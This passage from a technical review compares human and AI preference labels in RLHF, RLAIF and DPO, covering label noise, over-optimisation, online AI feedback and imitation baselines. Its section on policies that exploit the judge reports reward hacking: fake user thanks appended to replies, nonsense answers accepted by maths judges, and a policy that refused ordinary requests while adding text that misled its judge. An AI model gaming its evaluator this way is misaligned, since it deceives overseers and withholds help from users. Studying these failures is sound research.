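The AI-rated dataset did better with both models, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and size. A language model rated about 35% of HelpSteer's prompts as average or worse, and more than three quarters of UltraFeedback's as good or excellent. Djuhera and colleagues also checked the ratings with a separate reward model, which scored the preferred response higher in roughly 70–80% of pairs in both datasets. By that rough measure, neither source of ratings was clearly more reliable, so the prompts and responses may explain the whole difference.

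### Noisy labels and over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised policies showed over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while response quality falls. Dubois and colleagues used AlpacaFarm to test whether over-optimisation depends on the source of the labels.

The experiments increased the amount of optimisation by training with PPO for longer, picking the best response from a larger set, and fine-tuning on responses picked that way. With labels from humans or from the noisy simulated crowd, win rates rose and then fell as the reward increased. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall.

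Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels partly cause over-optimisation. A new label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy crowd and 10% for GPT-4. Over-optimisation was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the reversed labels, but it also seemed to appear with reversed labels alone.

Simple arithmetic shows how much random reversals can cost. If a labeller prefers response B with probability $q$, reversing a quarter of the labels changes that probability to

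$$0.75\,q + 0.25\,(1-q) = 0.25 + 0.5\,q.$$

Flipping 25% of labels at random halves each preference's distance from 50%. A pair on which everyone prefers B looks like one on which only 75% do, and an even split stays even. Measuring a difference half as large with the same precision takes about four times as many labels, so AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels carried about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. Random mistakes cancel out only with enough data. With too little, the reward model overrates some responses by chance, and a policy trained to maximise its score shifts towards those responses.

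This suggests that AI labels have an advantage when data are scarce, since a single prompted model is much more consistent than a crowd of annotators. In AlpacaFarm, though, human judges still preferred the policy trained on the noisier human labels, so consistency didn't make up for whatever GPT-4's labels lacked. Google trained its reward models on at least four times as many pairs, so random noise in its human labels would have done less harm.

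The finding that GPT-4's labels avoid over-optimisation is also weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 both provided the labels and judged the results in that part of the experiment. If training on those labels had given the policy a habit that GPT-4 rates highly but people dislike, GPT-4 would have scored the habit as an improvement. People judged only one version of that policy, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rated it lower after more training.

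In Wu's experiments, standard accuracy was a poor indicator of noise in a reward model's training labels. Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the full HH dataset of about 161,000 pairs, with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed at random. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, and with 30% reversed it was still above 61%. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

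A smaller gap isn't necessarily a problem. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learns correctly from noisy labels should produce smaller gaps. If people prefer a response 90% of the time, the ideal gap is 2.2, and reversing 16% of the labels lowers it to 1.2. Halving every gap leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. In reinforcement learning, it has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer can undo it by choosing a smaller β.

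Label noise changed Wu's reward models in other, more worrying ways. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of pairs differently from the original model, although its accuracy had hardly changed. Some of these differences would arise between any two training runs. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. When labels carry little information about content, simple features such as length make up more of what the model can learn, and a policy can easily exploit length.

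Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then had each reward model choose the answer it scored highest from larger and larger sets. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the chosen answers improved, as judged by a reward model trained on the original HH labels. With half the labels reversed, the choices were no better than random. But each reward model's own scores kept rising as the sets grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. Because the judge was also a reward model, the experiment measures the loss of the preferences recorded in the original labels and does not directly measure how much worse people would find the answers.

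The study's wider concern is choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Wu's 50 participants picked the better of two responses and then explained some of their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had *rejected* and described it as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these switches and often gave reasons for preferring the rejected response. The typical language model was also easily swayed, changing its choice 91% of the time when Wu repeated that choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider.

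These results suggest that many preferences between two chatbot replies are weak, which fits the low agreement on HH. They don't mean that 91% of human labels are wrong, because a real labelling system records the choice before anyone can switch it. People also don't normally argue with an AI labeller after its first answer.

Which pairs are mislabelled may matter as much as how many. Wu also reversed 30% of the labels by choosing the pairs with the widest score gaps, and separately by choosing those with the narrowest. Reversing the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, but reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. This is surprising, since a wrong label on two almost equal responses should do little harm. Human and AI labellers both probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, although a labeller that guesses on these pairs does less damage than one that gets every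 one wrong. Overall agreement doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of labeller, so a developer who checks AI labels against human ones should look separately at the close pairs and test whether the disagreements there lean in a consistent direction.

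## AI feedback given during training

A reward model learns from responses collected before reinforcement learning begins. As training changes the policy, its responses resemble the earlier ones less and less, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". In Google's summarisation experiment, the reward models were partly stale from the start because they had learned from summaries written by OpenAI's models and Reddit users rather than by PaLM 2.

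Developers can collect labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model, but every round takes time. Having people label responses at every training step is rarely affordable. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, found that a visible change in a policy's behaviour took about 2,000 steps and 256,000 samples. Human labels for those samples would cost about $170,000 at Google's estimate of 67 cents each, and training would have to pause at each step while people judged 128 pairs. A language model can judge the pairs as part of the training loop.

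### Rating responses directly

In direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues drop the reward model. An off-the-shelf model reads the prompt and a single response, and rates the response from 1 to 10. For summaries, the instructions describe 1 as awful and 10 as perfect. The researchers take the probability $P(i)$ that the model assigns to each rating, rescale the ten probabilities to add up to one, and compute the average rating $s$. They then rescale it to a reward $r$ between −1 and 1, which a straight-line formula does as follows:

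$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i), \qquad r = \frac{s - 5.5}{4.5}.$$

Suppose the policy writes two summaries of the beach post. The labeller assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ratings of 6, 7 and 8 for the first summary, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the second. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.1 and 6.9, so the rewards are 0.36 and 0.31. The policy can learn from this difference, which would be lost if the reward used only the most likely rating.

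The labeller now has to rate every response the policy writes during training, which would be nearly a million summaries on the schedule of Google's main summarisation experiment. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues used the small PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. The table compares the resulting policy with their earlier one, which was trained using a reward model fitted to PaLM 2 XS's labels.

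| Comparison | Win rate | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: direct RLAIF against SFT | 74% | 65% |
| Summaries: RLAIF with a reward model against SFT | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries: direct RLAIF against RLAIF with a reward model | 60% | 56% |
| Helpful dialogue: direct RLAIF against SFT | 66% | – |

Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF did better because the policy received the labeller's judgements directly, with no reward model that could become outdated as the policy changed. The change of format may also have helped, since rating one response at a time avoids the strong position bias that PaLM 2 XS showed in comparisons. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Direct Advantage Regression* that AI scores agree with people more consistently than AI preferences do. The strength of optimisation may also have differed, since a reward between −1 and 1 balances differently against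 the KL penalty than a reward model's score does. Training a reward model on PaLM 2 XS's ratings of the old summaries would have shown how much the format contributed.

Direct rating does not always beat a reward model. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each, keeping the prompts and training budget the same. The direct ratings, from 0 to 10, came from the off-the-shelf Qwen 3.5 35B. With these ratings, the policy's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 57.1 to 64.6, while with the reward model it fell to 56.1. On WritingBench, a writing test, the policy's score rose from 50.4 to 58.7 with the reward model but only to 53.2 with direct ratings. When Qwen also graded each response against a checklist written for that prompt, the WritingBench score reached 58.4.

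### Learning from its own ratings

Google's run on helpful dialogue, unlike the summarisation runs, used the same checkpoint, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS, as both labeller and starting policy, which made it strict self-improvement. A model can learn from its own ratings if it judges answers better than it writes them. It produces good and bad answers to the same question, and training makes the ones it rates highly more common. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested a simpler form of self-grading on factual questions. They rewarded models for giving the answer that most of their own earlier samples agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" where the samples disagreed. On new questions, these models scored, on average, within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with the correct answers.

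The same experiments suggest that training removed the need for repeated sampling but added very little knowledge. Even models trained with the correct answers did no better on new questions than the untrained model did when it sampled 32 answers per question and abstained where they disagreed most.

### Comparing fresh responses

Guo and colleagues also removed the reward model, but they kept the comparison format. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt. PaLM 2 L compares them in both orders, and the response with the higher average probability is treated as preferred. The DPO loss then updates the policy. They call this online AI feedback, and they compared it with "offline" DPO trained on the human labels in the TL;DR and HH datasets. Both policies started from PaLM 2 XS after supervised fine-tuning.

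Three human raters scored the responses from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

| Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Average score, online | Average score, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpful dialogue | 59% | 21% | 20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

Two alternatives to the DPO loss gave similar results on summaries. Raters also compared four summaries at once. They preferred the one from online DPO 58% of the time, the one from offline DPO 7% of the time, and those from RLHF and RLAIF 6% and 3% of the time. The other 26% were ties.

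Online DPO produced much longer responses, which probably explains some of its lead. When Guo and colleagues grouped summaries by length, it still scored higher than the other methods within the groups. For helpful dialogue, they also changed the labeller's instructions to favour short answers. The average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and the score dropped from 4.08 to 3.72, still above offline DPO's 3.44. With human labels, changing the criterion like this would normally require a new round of labelling.

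In the harmless dialogue comparison, the offline and online policies were also trained on labels that used different criteria. Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful reply, whereas Guo and colleagues told PaLM 2 L to choose the more "helpful and harmless" one. Online training therefore rewarded useful answers in a way that offline training did not, and human raters scoring overall quality would have favored those answers.

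### Who labels, and when

The main comparison between online and offline DPO changes two things at once: who gives the labels and whether the labelled responses are fresh.

| Labeller | Pairs fixed before training | Pairs from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Offline DPO | Not tested |
| PaLM 2 L | Not tested with DPO | Online DPO |

Measuring the labeller's effect requires changing only the labels and keeping the same pairs and training method. Google's main comparison of RLHF and RLAIF did roughly this and found a tie on summaries and helpful dialogue. To measure the effect of fresh pairs, the same labeller must judge pairs collected before training for one policy and pairs from the current policy for another. Adding a DPO policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels for the old pairs would have allowed both comparisons.

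A control experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to isolating freshness. They trained another online DPO policy on labels from RLAIF's reward model, which had learned from PaLM 2 L's labels on the old pairs. With Google's Gemini Pro as the judge, this policy beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained directly on PaLM 2 L's labels. Both policies trained on their own fresh responses, and both sets of labels originated with PaLM 2 L, so the gap must come from the reward model. It could reflect either staleness or the reward model's failure to fully reproduce the judgments of the much larger PaLM 2 L. Retraining the reward model on recent responses would have separated these explanations.

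Freshness cannot be the whole explanation, because the choice of labeller also made a large difference. The next table shows win rates on summaries, again judged by Gemini Pro, for online DPO with three labellers, all of which labelled fresh responses.

| Labeller | Against SFT | Against offline DPO (human labels) | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2 S | 87% | 47% | 64% |
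| PaLM 2 L | 95% | 82% | 87% |

Fresh labels from the smallest model, PaLM 2 XS, were no better for training than old labels from people. Ratings by Gemini Pro and by people both showed this, although the gap was smaller in the human ratings. Human raters gave the policy trained with PaLM 2 XS an average of 3.41, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF. The advantage of online feedback in this study therefore depended on a strong labeller as well as fresh responses.

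In Google's experiments with reward models, by contrast, replacing PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller barely changed the win rate. Perhaps a stale reward model limits how much a policy can gain from a better labeller. If so, a tie between human and AI labels in that setting is weak evidence of which would be better with fresh responses.

### Policies that exploit the judge

A model whose verdicts serve directly as the reward is usually called a judge. Using one avoids staleness but not over-optimisation, because the policy can still find responses that the judge overrates. Guo and colleagues saw an early case in helpful dialogue, where their policy began adding the user's next message to its replies, thanking the assistant for being so helpful. They stopped this by telling the judge to treat such replies as unhelpful.

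Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied a reward almost identical to that of direct RLAIF, the probability-weighted average of a score from 0 to 9. They treated the ratings of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, fine-tuned smaller Qwen 3 models to imitate them, and used these smaller models as judges to train three policies. When the judges scored without reasoning, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and declined later, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the decline. It occurred even with the largest judge, whose ratings had agreed closely with those of gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88).

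A policy can exploit an AI judge even when the judge reasons before scoring. Policies trained with such judges also received high ratings from gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that one policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into accepting the refusal. The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Checking a policy with a second AI judge may therefore miss exploitation that a person would notice at once.

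These judges were fine-tuned, so the results don't show how quickly a policy would exploit an off-the-shelf judge. When Liu and colleagues used an original Qwen 3 model as a reasoning judge, the policies improved very little.

Exploitation also depends on whether the policy produces what the judge overrates. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to an AI judge's scores, such as a bonus for responses that praise themselves. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training without a bonus raised the policy's result on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The researchers suspect that the other two settings didn't show this pattern because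 the policy rarely produced the favoured feature.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction. They studied judges that compare a policy's answer to a maths problem with the correct one, and sometimes accept nonsense such as a lone "{". A trick's "exposure" is the expected number of times per training step that the policy uses it and gets rewarded:

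$$E = N\,p\,f,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ the share that use the trick and $f$ the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses, a trick used 2% of the time and accepted 61% of the time has an exposure of 3.1.

The untrained policy almost never used such tricks, so the researchers taught it some of them before reinforcement learning. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs, and in all 12 the first trick it adopted was the one with the highest exposure. In three control runs without this preparation, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only response in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. A developer can estimate exposure before training by sampling the policy and testing the judge on those samples. Summaries and dialogue,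 however, have no answer key to show which accepted responses are tricks.

A judge's errors can also spread to the model it trains without any trick. Yue and Vance used judges to teach models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge, set to accept only answers it was very confident in, rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions it had not seen in training, the trained Llama 3.1 8B then declined to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it still knew most of the capitals.

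This loss did not show up in overall accuracy or abstention rates. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. With a more lenient threshold, the model still named the former capitals but kept guessing when it didn't know. With the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, the model learned to abstain and still named all the former capitals it knew.

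## Whether the gains come from the labels

Equal performance from policies trained on human and AI labels is weak evidence about the labels unless worse labels would have produced a worse policy. Singhal and colleagues' results with length-only rewards had already given reason to doubt that they would, and two studies from 2024 gave more. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained policies on labels that disagreed with human labels on two in five pairs, and these policies scored as well as those trained on human labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, trained policies to imitate the labelling model's own answers, without using preference labels, and these policies did as well as those trained with RLAIF or better.

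### A labeller with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li filtered HH to about 100,000 training pairs and used the human labels on only part of them. They trained OPT-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, on that part, first to imitate the replies people had preferred and then with DPO. They then had the small model relabel the remaining pairs, ignoring the human labels.

The researchers label each pair by calculating DPO's implicit reward for both replies, rather than by asking the labeller to answer "1" or "2". A reply's implicit reward is β times the change that DPO made to the small model's log-probability for that reply, and the reply with the higher reward counts as preferred. In an example with invented numbers, DPO raises the log-probability of reply A from −40 to −38 and lowers that of reply B from −30 to −31. With a β of 0.1, A's reward is 0.2 and B's is −0.1, so A is labelled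 as preferred, even though the model is still far more likely to write B.

The researchers then trained larger policies on the relabelled pairs in two stages. Each policy first learned to imitate the chosen replies, then learned through DPO to prefer them to the rejected ones. The labels therefore determined both what each policy imitated and what it learned to prefer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same policies on the same pairs with the original human labels.

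A separate reward model built on Mistral 7B scored the results. An OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 2.2 before any tuning, 4.63 with human labels and 4.84 with the small model's labels. Mistral 7B, as the policy, scored 7.19 with human labels and 7.90 with the small model's labels. The small model's labels also matched or beat human labels for OPT policies of up to 13 billion parameters, and on TL;DR summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy scored 4.55 with labels from GPT-Neo-125M and 4.87 with labels from Pythia-160M, two other models of similar size to the small labeller.

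These results better support the claim that the small model's labels matched human labels than the claim that they beat them. When Tao and Li repeated the main experiment with five other random splits of the data, the average scores were 4.81 for the small model's labels and 4.67 for human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The difference of 0.14 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.23. GPT-4 also compared policies trained on the two kinds of labels, using 100 prompts for each of five base models, and each kind of policy won about half the time. The policies therefore tied according to a reward model and GPT-4, but no human raters judged the responses, so the study doesn't show whether people like them equally.

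The small labeller is also not an off-the-shelf model, because it was trained on human preference labels, including 46,000 for TL;DR. The study tests whether a small model can extend human labels to new pairs, not whether a prompted model can replace them.

That training probably explains why, in some runs, GPT-4's labels produced a lower-scoring policy than OPT-125M's did, when Tao and Li had GPT-4 label the pairs using a prompt based on Google's. OPT-125M had learned the crowdworkers' tastes from HH, as Google's reward model for human labels had, but a prompted GPT-4 could not. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found an extreme case of the same problem, in which Qwen 3 14B matched 90% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset that GPT-4 ranked, but only 47% of those in HH, slightly below chance. The prompt or the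 labelling procedure may be partly to blame, because older Qwen models agreed with HH much more often in the study by He and colleagues.

### Labels that contradict people

OPT-125M's labels matched the human ones on 60.6% of pairs. To find out how the other 39.4% affected the policy, Tao and Li trained one policy only on the OPT-125M labels that matched the human ones and another only on those that were the opposite. For comparison, they reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels and split that set in the same way.

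The table shows the final scores for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The quality gap is the reward model's average score for the chosen replies minus its average score for the rejected ones. For the three random sets, the gap is an estimate based on averages for the whole dataset.

| Training labels | Match with human labels | Quality gap | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, all pairs | 100% | 1.5 | 4.63 |
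| OPT-125M, all pairs | 60.6% | 1.2 | 4.84 |
| OPT-125M, only pairs where it matched people | 100% | 2.3 | 4.78 |
| OPT-125M, only pairs where it contradicted people | 0% | −0.4 | 4.01 |
| Human, a random 39.4% reversed | 60.6% | 0.3 | 3.91 |
| Human, only the pairs not reversed | 100% | 1.5 | 4.57 |
| Human, only the reversed pairs | 0% | −1.5 | 1.53 |

The policy in the fourth row learned only from labels that contradicted human judgments. Surprisingly, it still gained 1.79 over the untuned model, about three quarters of the gain from human labels.

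Tao and Li conclude that human labels are often wrong. On 44.3% of the pairs where OPT-125M's label differed from the human label, the reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher. In one example, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The crowdworker preferred a reply that was only a question about whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients, while OPT-125M's label favored a reply that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. They add that most disagreements fall on close pairs. When GPT-4 judged the same pair ten times, its majority choice received 84% of the votes on pairs where the labels matched and 66% where they differed.

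The evidence that the disputed pairs were close is stronger than the evidence that the crowdworkers made mistakes. If two replies are about equally good, a judge will side with OPT-125M about half the time, whether or not the crowdworker made a mistake. The reward model sided with OPT-125M on 44% of the disputed pairs and GPT-4 did so on 46%, so both slightly favoured the human choice.

Alternatively, the score may depend little on the labels, because the policy first imitates the chosen replies. On the disputed pairs, the replies that OPT-125M chose averaged 5.17 and the ones it rejected averaged 5.53, both far above the untuned model's 2.2. The untuned model had learned only to predict text, so imitating almost any of these replies, including ones that people had rejected, would have made it a better assistant.

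The last row of the table rules out the strong form of this reading. When every label reversed the human choice on a random sample of pairs, the policy scored 1.53, below the untuned model, even though it had imitated replies with an average score of about 4.2. DPO then pushed it away from the better replies, which lowered its score by more than imitation had raised it. Labels also mattered in the two sets with 60.6% agreement, where the policy trained on labels with random errors scored almost a full point lower than the one trained on labels with OPT-125M's errors.

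The harm from labelling errors therefore depends greatly on which pairs the labeller gets wrong. OPT-125M made its errors on pairs where a wrong label did little harm. Other systematic errors can do more harm than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, a 2026 study of noisy labels, reversing 40% of HH labels at random cut a DPO model's accuracy from 63.3% to 57.0%, and reversals that depended on length cut it to 52.0%.

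DPO can also raise the score without imitation. When Tao and Li skipped the imitation stage and ran DPO directly on the untuned model, the score rose by about 1.6 points, to 3.83 with OPT-125M's labels and 3.77 with human ones. The source of the labels again made almost no difference. The tables include no policy trained by imitation alone, so the 2.4-point gain can't be divided between the two stages.

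### The same method with larger policies

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) reran this method as a baseline for their own, with policies of up to 14 billion parameters. The labellers were OPT-125M for OPT policies and Qwen 2.5 0.5B for Qwen policies. The table shows how often a reward model scored a policy's response higher after DPO than before, averaged over four policy sizes.

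| Task and policies | Human labels | Small model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH, OPT | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| HH, Qwen 2.5 | 67.3% | 68.1% |
| TL;DR, OPT | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 | 58.1% | 58.7% |

The tie on HH held for the newer models, and for the largest Qwen policy the small model's labels did slightly better, at 81.4% against 78.8%. But when Afzali and colleagues trained labellers by this method, the labellers agreed with human labels on only about 52% of HH pairs, barely above chance and well below the 60.6% in the original study. Labels this poor are unlikely to have carried as much information as human ones, so the tie suggests a fault in the measure.

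The starting point is probably at fault. Each policy first learned to imitate the replies marked as better in its own labels, and was then scored against the model from that imitation stage. Poor labels may produce a poor starting model, which is easier to beat. The scores also come from single runs and vary a good deal. Afzali and colleagues report 71.5% in one comparison and 64.4% in another for what appears to be the same 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human labels from HH.

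On TL;DR, the OPT result was the opposite. Human labels gave a modest improvement, while DPO with the small model's labels gave none. The original study had found the small model's labels better on this task at every policy size.

### Imitating the labeller's own answers

Sharma and colleagues raised a different objection, that developers who pay GPT-4 to judge a weak model's responses could have it answer the prompts instead. Their experiments use a strong model in up to three roles. As teacher, it writes answers for the policy to imitate. As critic, which this report calls the labeller, it picks the better of two responses. As evaluator, it compares the finished policy's responses with those of Davinci003, the baseline in AlpacaFarm, on the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark.

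The training prompts were about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The answers in ShareGPT come from GPT-3.5, so developers who trained on them and then used preference labels from GPT-4 were using a weaker model for the answers than for the labels. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the labels were making up for the weaker model's answers.

The RLAIF policies imitated the teacher on 10% of the prompts and then had preference training with DPO on the other 90%. This split was chosen because Llama 7B improved very little when the share of prompts used for imitation rose from 10% to 100%. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the policy after imitation, since this worked better than pairing two of the policy's own answers. The comparison policies imitated the teacher on all the prompts and had no preference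 training.

With GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic, RLAIF improved most base models by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But policies that imitated GPT-4's answers matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. The same was true when Claude replaced GPT-4.

The researchers then used the strong model as both teacher and critic. RLAIF gave little or no improvement over imitation on all the prompts, and with Claude and Llama 7B it did worse. One reason may be that each pair contained an answer from GPT-4 or Claude and one from a much weaker policy, so the critic must usually have picked its own. Such labels train the policy to write more like the teacher, which it had already learned to do through imitation.

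The evaluation should have favoured RLAIF, because the evaluator was the same model as the critic and used the same prompt, which means RLAIF policies were trained on the preferences used to score them. However, an evaluator may also score answers higher when they resemble its own, which would favour policies that imitate it. Human raters would have avoided both problems.

### Why good labels on weak answers may not be enough

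Uninformative pairs from a poor policy may explain the weak effect of labels. To test this, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on pairs that included Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on pairs that included Llama's. The table shows win rates against Davinci003, which have standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

| Policy being trained | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
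|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the policy moved the win rate by 23.5 points, compared with 2.6 for changing the source of the answers. Mistral did almost as well with Llama's answers as with its own. The limit on Llama's performance therefore seems to have come mostly from the model itself. Its internal representations may have made it less able to learn from preferences.

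The researchers illustrate another possible cause with a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of 100 actions, ranked by their true reward. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. The imitation policy learns from 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For the RLAIF policy, they draw 500,000 pairs of actions from the *student*, label every pair using the true reward, and fit a Bradley-Terry reward model $r_\phi$. They then calculate the best policy under the usual KL penalty by multiplying the student's probability for each action by $e^{r_\phi(a)/\beta}$, with a β of 0.1, and rescaling. RLAIF improves the student but leaves it well short of the best actions, and the imitation policy earns a higher average reward.

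The labels in this example are as good as labels can be, but the student hardly ever tries the good actions, so few pairs contain them. Suppose an action earns 0.4 more than the student's usual choice, but the student picks it a thousand times less often (these numbers are invented). Even with a perfect reward model, the exponential term raises the action's probability relative to the usual choice by a factor of only $e^4$, or about 55, so the new policy still picks it about 18 times less often. A smaller β would help in theory but would encourage reward hacking in practice.

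The example explains why labels on a weak policy's answers may help less than a strong model's own answers, but it only partly matches the experiments, because the real preference pairs always included a teacher's answer, and when GPT-4 was the teacher, many of those answers were good. Sharma and colleagues note that RLAIF could outperform imitation if the student sometimes chose actions above the 80th percentile, because RLAIF could then concentrate on those actions while imitation would keep reproducing the teacher's average ones.

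None of these experiments included a policy trained on human labels, so they cannot show whether human labels would have done better or worse than GPT-4's. The researchers also warn against concluding that imitation can replace RLHF. People compare answers more easily than they write them, so their labels can make a policy better than the human examples. A language model needs little compute to write a good answer, and comparing two answers may even take more compute than writing one, because the model must read both. This argument for collecting comparisons instead of answers therefore does not apply to AI labellers.

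### How much of preference training is imitation

Later work with stronger models supports part of this argument. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

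DPO can make good responses more likely only if they are chosen more often than they are rejected.

They tested this on Tulu 3 8B SFT, using a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Improving the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% when the rejected response was always the worst. Changing the rejected response while always choosing the best one moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

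In a further test, Pan and colleagues kept the best responses as the chosen ones and used the policy's own latest responses as the rejected ones. DPO raised the win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%. Plain imitation of the same chosen responses raised it to 35.8%, which is 93% of DPO's gain. Judgement still mattered, because something had to pick the best of the five responses, but preference training added little beyond imitating that choice.

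*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that preference training can do more than teach a model to imitate the responses it is trained on. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on responses from weaker models, so that imitation could not help. The table gives the model's average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other skills.

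| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitating the chosen responses of weaker models | 56.1 |
| DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones | 64.5 |
| Imitating its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, preferring its own responses to a 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, preferring the 3B model's responses to its own | 63.2 |

The gains from DPO are small, but imitating the same responses did harm, and reversing the labels removed the gain. A toy experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. A smaller Llama model normally wrote about six bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the number to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. The model had learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the number of headings in the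 examples. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the number stayed at about six.

It clearly matters, then, which response is labelled better, but picking it may not take much judgement. Geng and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on pairs of responses from two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's response as better. The trained model's average on eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 62.9 when GPT-4o labelled the same pairs. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, even though applying it doesn't require reading the responses. On such data, a tie between human and AI labels would be almost worthless as evidence, since labels based on model size would tie as well. HH is a harder test of a labeller because nearly all its replies come from models of the same size.

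Their results also qualify Sharma and colleagues' finding. DPO on responses from the 3-billion-parameter model improved Tulu more than imitating responses from a 72-billion-parameter model did. The researchers point out that Tulu had already been trained to imitate human-written and GPT-4o answers, so it had less to gain from more imitation. Sharma and colleagues started from models without instruction tuning. Imitating a strong model probably helps most when a model has not yet been trained this way, and preference training becomes more useful afterwards.

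The starting policy also matters in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) found that DPO matched or beat imitation of the same correct solutions for most student models. DPO failed for students that initially gave the correct solutions very low probability, but a round of imitation before DPO could fix this.

### Control arms

A comparison of human and AI labels therefore needs more arms than two policies and an SFT baseline. Each additional arm would use the same prompts and starting model.

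| Arm | Training | What a tie with the AI-label policy would mean |
|---|---|---|
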